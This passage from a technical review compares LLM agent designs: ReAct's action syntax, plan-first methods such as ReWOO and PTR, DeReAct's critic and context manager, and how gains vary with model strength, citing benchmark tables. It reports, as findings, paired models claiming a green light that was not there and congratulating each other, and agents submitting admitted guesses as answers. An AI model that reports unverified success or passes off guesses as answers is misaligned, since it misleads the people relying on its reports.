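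The difference is too large and consistent to dismiss, but the experiment can't show that the format caused it. The new method also has the model think first and consider every tool by name, doesn't make it write the reply at the same time, and uses about half as many input tokens. Johnson and colleagues propose five explanations, and the lighter format is only one of them. To isolate the effect of the format, they would have needed to test a JSON version with the same thinking line and checklist.

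The tasks were also unusually simple. The tools took no arguments, so the model never had to write a search term or a customer number, and each test lasted one turn. The 6,400 trials reuse 32 invented messages. Johnson, Pain and West work for PokketCoach, the company proposing the method. In *τ-bench*, whose tools take arguments, native tool calling instead beat the text formats with the strongest models.

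### What this means for a ReAct prompt

The original ReAct prompt already has the model reason before it formats, because the free-text thought comes before the line that a program parses. That line holds one command and one argument, so it is simpler than the JSON schema with a single reasoning field, which did not lower the accuracy of Fan's models. The evidence above gives little reason to think that labels and brackets in the 2022 style make a current model reason worse.

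This counts much more against variants that move or remove the thought. A developer may ask for one JSON object with separate fields for the thought and the action, so that a program can read both. The reasoning then has to follow JSON syntax too, which lowered the open models' scores by several points in Lee and colleagues' tests, though most closed models lost nothing. A developer may also drop the thought and force a call at every turn, which severely lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in mathematics. Only reasoning models can still think in that case, because they do so privately.

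The *GPTNT* benchmark (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can leave the model's thoughts unstructured and still parse its actions. Pairs of models play a video game in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the manual for defusing it. Each turn, the model writes its thoughts as free text inside one pair of XML tags, then a single action as a small JSON object inside another pair. Thoughts and action share a limit of 1,000 tokens.

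Parekh and colleagues decided against putting the thought inside the JSON because a JSON schema doesn't fix the order of the fields, and models often wrote the action before the thought. A model generates text in order, so a thought written after the action can justify it but not influence it. This objection doesn't apply to all constrained decoding. For example, the XML grammar that Lee and colleagues used accepts an answer only after the reasoning.

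The researchers rejected native tool calling for a different reason. It requires the program to send back a result after every call, but they wanted the players to judge each move's effect from the next picture of the bomb. In early trials, their software returned "Final response processed," which the models treated as a sign of success. After a wrong move, the player with the bomb would report a green light that wasn't there, and the two models congratulated each other while the timer ran down. In a ReAct prompt, the developer decides whether to return an observation and what it contains.

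Parekh and colleagues did not report scores for the same models with other formats, so GPTNT is an example of a design but doesn't measure its effect. None of the studies in this section tested a multi-step agent while changing only the syntax of its actions. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling, where a grammar ensures that a command will run as well as controlling its format.

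An invalid command hurts an agent more than a badly formatted answer hurts a model in a mathematics test. Fan and Lee and colleagues could often recover an answer from broken JSON, but an agent whose command fails to parse usually loses a turn. Constrained decoding could help a model like Claude 3 Haiku, which never produced a valid ALFWorld command, if it applied only to the action. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 decoder by Nguyen and colleagues that lets the model write freely until a trigger appears, then enforces the grammar. In a ReAct prompt, the "Action" label could serve as the trigger. The grammar would guarantee that the command parses, but not that it is the right command. Verma measured a modest slowdown of 5% to 27% when enforcing JSON on two small models.

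A ReAct prompt can still leave the model too little room to reason, the other problem these studies found. Its exemplars contain short thoughts, and the 2022 script capped each call at 100 tokens. A model that imitates those thoughts will reason briefly even though no grammar restricts it, and the cap may cut off a long thought before the action begins. Replacing the brackets with JSON, or JSON with plain language, won't fix this, but a higher token limit and exemplars with longer thoughts might.

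Syntax could matter more for a model fine-tuned on ReAct runs. *Lost in Formatting*, by Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro, reports more than 280 experiments with models fine-tuned to extract facts from text. Changing only the output format sometimes moved the score by over 40%, and no format was best across models and datasets. Extracting facts is a different task from choosing actions, but the result suggests training on two or three action formats before settling on one.

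## Which tasks and models gain from separating planning from tool use

Labels and brackets seem to be a small burden for current models, so any drawback of ReAct's structure more likely comes from the step constraint. Plan-first methods such as ReWOO remove that constraint. The question is on which tasks a model can choose all its calls before seeing any result and still do well, and whether the answer changes as models get stronger.

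### When a plan can be written in advance

A plan written in advance still works if a tool result changes only the details of later calls, but it fails if the result changes which call is needed.

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a task that suits planning in advance, which is finding out whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. A planner can write four calls: find Google in a database, find Instagram, follow the link from Instagram to its parent company, and compare the two companies' employee numbers. The planner doesn't need to know that the parent is Meta, because the next call is the comparison whatever name the database returns.

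Suppose an agent has to fix a program that crashes when it starts. It would first run the program and read the error message. If a package is missing, the agent should install it. If the fault is in the code, it should open the source file, and its next step depends on what it finds there. A planner could write a branch for each error it expects, but the plan wouldn't cover errors it didn't expect.

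According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, separating planning from tool use helps only when the environment is predictable enough for the original plan to hold at later steps. Sometimes the planner only needs to explore the environment first. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents that planned again after exploring a website completed significantly more of their subgoals, even though the new plans matched human plans less closely than the old ones.

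### Profile-Then-Reason

Profile-Then-Reason, or PTR, is Enabe's attempt to get most of the flexibility of ReAct from two or three model calls.

1. The model writes a workflow, which is an ordered list of tool calls. It also lists its assumptions, the steps most likely to break, and rules for adjusting a call if an earlier result meets some condition.
2. Ordinary code computes a risk score for the workflow and decides whether those rules apply.
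3. The code runs the calls, fills in values from earlier results and retries failed calls with changed inputs.
4. The code scores the record of the run, looking for signs of trouble.
5. If the score is too low, or a step failed beyond recovery, the model may rewrite the workflow once, and the code runs the new version.
6. The model reads the results and writes the answer.

The score in step 4 is

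$$\kappa = \max\Big(0,\ 1 - \sum_i \alpha_i n_i\Big)$$

where $n_i$ counts one kind of event (failed steps, empty results, very short results, adjustment rules that fired) and $\alpha_i$ sets how much each such event costs. The sum also includes a penalty for other problems. The check counts events and doesn't read the results. A search that returns a long page about the wrong person therefore passes, and the model never gets its chance to repair the plan.

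Enabe compared PTR with ReAct on 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. The benchmarks included NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, and AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Both methods could search Wikipedia and look up text on a page, and ReAct could take at most eight steps.

| Exact match, %: PTR / ReAct | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average gap |
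|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66 / 16 | 76 / 58 | 78 / 70 | 82 / 52 | +26.5 |
| NQ-Open | 26 / 6 | 30 / 2 | 47 / 16 | 38 / 0 | +29.2 |
| StrategyQA | 58 / 36 | 72 / 78 | 82 / 78 | 80 / 72 | +7.0 |
| GSM8K | 84 / 38 | 96 / 90 | 66 / 86 | 98 / 78 | +12.9 |
| AQuA-RAT | 18 / 6 | 86 / 88 | 32 / 78 | 78 / 90 | −12.0 |
| HotpotQA | 12 / 8 | 2 / 27 | 12 / 36 | 8 / 17 | −13.2 |

PTR won 16 of the 24 comparisons. Each score comes from a single run, and Enabe warns that gaps under about 10 points may be noise. PTR led by more than that in 11 comparisons and ReAct in 5.

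The wins on TriviaQA and NQ-Open fit the rule, since one or two searches usually answer the question and the planner can write them in advance. But ReAct's NQ-Open scores are hard to believe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got none of the 50 questions right, though it could probably answer many of them without tools. Enabe attributes this to loops of reworded searches. Another possibility is that ReAct answered in full sentences, which exact match counts as wrong.

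GSM8K and AQuA-RAT are mathematics tests, so Wikipedia is little help and the results reveal almost nothing about when to plan tool calls.

ReAct's wins on HotpotQA are weaker evidence for the rule than they seem. Enabe attributes them to the second search often depending on a name found by the first, as in a question about which university the director of *Inception* attended. But the missing name changes only a detail of the plan, since the planner can write "look up the education of #E1" without knowing the director. ReWOO did this and, even with the much weaker gpt-3.5-turbo, got about 30% on exact match, close behind ReAct, while PTR never got above 12%. The gap is probably because ReWOO can ask a language model to pull the director's name out of an article, while PTR fills the placeholder using fixed rules. So PTR's failure on HotpotQA probably comes from its rules and not from planning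 in advance.

PTR cost $6.29 over the whole experiment, 12% less than ReAct's $7.12. PTR was cheaper on three benchmarks and more expensive on TriviaQA and the two mathematics tests.

### The same agent with a long or a short plan

Otani and colleagues ran a cleaner test. Their step-by-step agent chooses each action $a_t$ from the question $q$ and everything so far:

$$a_t \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

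The plan-first agent chooses all its actions from the question alone, $(a_1, \ldots, a_T) \sim \pi(q)$. If call $k$ fails, it writes a new plan from $\pi(q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_k, o_k)$. The step-by-step agent has the same inputs at that point, so the two agents differ only in how often they use observations to choose actions.

The two agents' prompts differed only in whether they requested the entire plan or one action at a time. Both agents had the same tools and the same ten worked examples, and each could make up to 30 tool calls. Four of the benchmarks consist of questions about a structured database. Each question in the fifth combines up to five HotpotQA questions. The table shows averages across four models: GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash.

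| Benchmark | Accuracy, plan first (%) | Accuracy, step by step (%) | Input tokens, plan first | Input tokens, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 86.2 | 85.9 | 24,900 | 90,400 |
| GrailQA | 77.4 | 73.5 | 14,100 | 33,100 |
| WebQSP | 77.9 | 76.8 | 6,200 | 20,900 |
| GraphQ | 65.2 | 60.3 | 17,700 | 35,800 |
| Combined HotpotQA | 56.0 | 58.3 | 26,100 | 43,600 |

The agent that planned first and the one that worked step by step scored within four points of each other in 17 of the 20 pairings of model and benchmark. In the other three, planning first scored 15 points higher on GrailQA and 17 higher on GraphQ with Gemini 3 Flash, and working step by step scored 10 points higher on the combined HotpotQA questions with Qwen3.

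Gemini's problem was that it looped when working step by step, repeating an identical call at least once on 29% of GrailQA questions and 36% of GraphQ questions. As a plan-first agent, it did so on 2% and 0%. In one run, it had to find out whether the directors John Schlesinger and Barbara Albert were also writers and producers. The step-by-step agent searched for Schlesinger's occupations, got an error, reworded the search, got another error, and then sent the same search again. The plan-first agent, which had to write a plan for the whole question after each failure, turned to Albert for a while and then came back to Schlesinger with a more specific search. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to plan all the way to the answer makes a model less likely to retry the same step.

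They also made the tools worse by requiring exact database terms or returning only the top search result. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for both methods, though Gemini again lost more when it worked step by step.

The HotpotQA result supports the suspicion about PTR. In this test, the tools were small agents that took a question and returned a short answer, so a fixed rule had nothing to extract. Planning first roughly matched working step by step for three of the four models.

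Two features of the test limit what it can show about ReAct. The models had to write their calls as a JSON list, which seems to have left no room for written thoughts. For the two models without private reasoning, the step-by-step agent was therefore closer to the actions-only baseline of 2022 than to ReAct. The token savings are also mostly in input, which caching makes cheap. The plan-first agents wrote more output than the step-by-step ones with every model except GPT-5 mini, which has to reason afresh at each step and wrote 1.4 to 2.2 times as much when working step by step.

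### Plans for longer tasks

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared several kinds of agent on longer tasks, including ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified and WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. One agent was plain ReAct, and another was ReAct with a plan in its prompt. In two others, a program made the model follow its plan, either without changes or with a chance to revise the rest after every step. Each table cell gives the success rates of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, in that order.

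| Success, % | ReAct | ReAct with a plan | Fixed plan | Plan revised after each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 / 53.5 / 11.2 | 48.0 / 54.0 / 15.3 | 55.6 / 55.0 / 51.5 | 63.3 / 66.2 / 55.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 / 17.9 / 12.7 | 36.0 / 22.3 / 12.6 | 37.2 / 30.3 / 24.7 | 39.5 / 23.9 / 17.0 |
| WebArena | 45.5 / 33.2 / 31.8 | 47.2 / 33.8 / 30.4 | 37.2 / 36.4 / 29.0 | 38.9 / 31.5 / 36.4 |

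On ALFWorld, revising the plan beat the fixed plan with all three models, as one would expect in a game where the player has to search for things. On SWE-bench, the fixed plan did better with Qwen and Gemma, by 6 and 8 points respectively. This is surprising because debugging is a standard example of a task where each result decides the next call. The fixed plans may have worked because they were coarse, averaging about five steps. Fixing most bugs involves the same stages of finding the fault, changing the code and running the tests, so a model can plan those stages in advance and still choose each command as it goes.

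Putting a plan in a ReAct agent's prompt changed its success rate by less than five percentage points in all nine cases. Outside WebArena, the agent carried out its plan in order in only 12% to 45% of runs. The rule-based check used to measure this agreed only modestly with human readers, who agreed no better with each other.

Adding a planning stage to ReAct doesn't reliably save tokens, since the model still reads every result. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) reports that ReAct with Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 99,126 tokens per task, while versions with an added planning stage used between 95,993 and 123,526. In *Prefix Executability* (2026), adding a planner and a checker to ReAct on airline and retail tasks raised token use by 7% to 27% and waiting time by 8% to 46%, depending on the model. The large savings in ReWOO and in Otani's experiment come from skipping the model calls between tool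 calls, which planning alone doesn't do.

Enabe suggests a router that sends each task to PTR or ReAct according to its type. Oota and colleagues tried a similar approach, having the model choose a planning style for each task. The models chose some styles more often than others, but their choices worked no better than picking styles at random in the same proportions. Using the single best style for all tasks beat the models' choices in nearly every case.

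### Separate checks in place of a plan

Like ReAct, DeReAct works one step at a time without planning ahead, but the model that does the work no longer decides whether a command may run or whether the task is finished.

In Vohra and colleagues' system, a model called the Brain writes a thought and a command, as in ReAct. A second model, the Critic, checks the command for syntax errors and for violations of the task's rules (or, in coding tasks, for security problems). If the Critic rejects the command, it doesn't run and the Brain gets an explanation. After each command that runs, a third model, the Context Manager, rewrites a summary of what the results have established, leaving out the Brain's unverified reasoning. The agent can stop only when the Context Manager judges that this summary supports the answer.

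Vohra and colleagues tested DeReAct on SWE-bench Verified and on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Costs are per run at list prices, without caching.

| Brain | GAIA, %: ReAct → DeReAct | SWE-bench, %: ReAct → DeReAct | GAIA, mean cost | SWE-bench, mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9 → 41.4 | 37.0 → 44.0 | $0.02 → $3.67 | $0.32 → $2.79 |
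| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3 → 54.5 | 48.9 → 54.1 | $0.57 → $5.08 | $3.55 → $5.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6 → 62.6 | 65.9 → 65.6 | $1.70 → $4.85 | $3.94 → $3.94 |

Qwen3 gained 6.5 and 7.0 points, Sonnet 4.2 and 5.2, and Opus nothing beyond noise. Sonnet's gain on GAIA could also be chance.

The weaker models' gains are less attractive once cost is included. On GAIA, Sonnet with plain ReAct scored 9 points higher than Qwen3 with DeReAct and cost less than a sixth as much on average. A few very long runs inflate the averages (the limit was 1,000 steps), but the median Sonnet run was also cheaper, at $0.13 against $0.35. The stronger model is probably the better choice for anyone who can use it.

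The Critic and the Context Manager helped on different benchmarks. On SWE-bench, Qwen3 gained 6.6 points with only the Critic and lost 3.5 points with only the Context Manager. On GAIA, most of the gain came from the Context Manager.

DeReAct also changed how well the evidence supported the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed Opus 4.5's GAIA runs without seeing the correct answers. It judged that 20% of ReAct's correct answers lacked complete evidence, and in 5.6% the agent had said it was guessing. Admitted guesses made up 47% of ReAct's wrong answers, compared with 32% of DeReAct's. Vohra and colleagues also looked at tasks where the Context Manager had rejected an answer and DeReAct then failed. ReAct solved 15.6% of these, but only a fifth of those successes had complete evidence. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some of ReAct's GAIA score comes from lucky guesses that a stricter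 agent wouldn't submit. A benchmark doesn't penalize such guesses, but they might matter to someone who has to act on the answer.

### Do stronger models gain less?

The DeReAct results suggest that models that often skip testing gain more from separating planning from tool use, plausibly because a separate check on whether the work is finished catches more of their mistakes. Qwen3 ran appropriate tests in only 4.6% of its SWE-bench runs, while Sonnet and Opus did so in about 80%.

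Other work on coding agents finds the same trend for the harness, the program that surrounds the model and runs its tools. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares a minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, with a fuller one, OpenCode. OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with Qwen3.7-Max, and the two were about level with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 34.3 and 33.7. But OpenCode also made little difference to the older DeepSeek-R1, so the largest gains went to models in the middle. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published SWE-bench scores. Depending on the harness, scores range from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range is narrower partly because it covers fewer harnesses.

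The trend doesn't hold everywhere. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a ten-model comparison in which the trend reversed on open-ended work across a whole code repository, where stronger models gained more. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on the design of the agent, but found evidence against it.

Starace compared ReAct with two designs that plan first. In one, the model writes a plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The other adds a rater that reviews progress. With runs spoiled by a software fault excluded, the gap between the best and worst design on the easier GAIA questions was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, as predicted. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner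 and rater. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on these questions with planning but no rater, scoring 86.0% at 23 cents per correct answer, the lowest cost of any result. GPT-5.5 gained about 6 points at most. Haiku, the weakest model, scored only 22.6% on the easier questions when it had to plan first.

Starace had also predicted that planning would help most on questions with attached files. This held in one of ten cases, and excluding the spoiled runs eliminated that one. Only 16 questions had attached files, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the harder ones correctly with ReAct.

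### How good was the ReAct agent?

Part of Starace's 28-point gap comes from a difference in tools. The ReAct agent had a web browser that it had to operate page by page, while the other two agents had a search tool. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls and the plan-first agent averaged 6.4. The tools alone would lead one to expect this difference, whatever the plan contributed.

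The same doubt applies to most of these studies, and the researchers who built the ReAct baseline were usually also proposing a competing method. Oota and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 44.0% of ALFWorld games as a ReAct agent, while Zhao and colleagues got 85.1% from ReAct with the same model and benchmark. Oota's fixed plan and revised plan would both have scored far below that higher baseline. In the DeReAct study, the ReAct baseline used the stricter prompt that bans planning ahead.

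A new method can also look better than it is if researchers put more effort into tuning it than the baseline. Vohra and colleagues tried four versions of the Context Manager with Opus on GAIA and reported the best one in their main table, but they used a single ReAct prompt throughout. Two of the other Context Manager versions scored 3 and 5 points below ReAct, because the smaller Haiku model was checking the work of a stronger one.

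Otani and colleagues had no new system to promote and matched the two agents most closely, and they found a tie on accuracy and a large saving in input tokens. I would trust that result further than the double-digit wins, at least for questions over stable databases and documents. The main gap is that neither Otani and colleagues nor Starace tested planning first against a reasoning model that calls its native tools and keeps its reasoning between calls. Otani and colleagues left out native tool calling because it doesn't fit a full plan, and Starace turned off private reasoning for every model.
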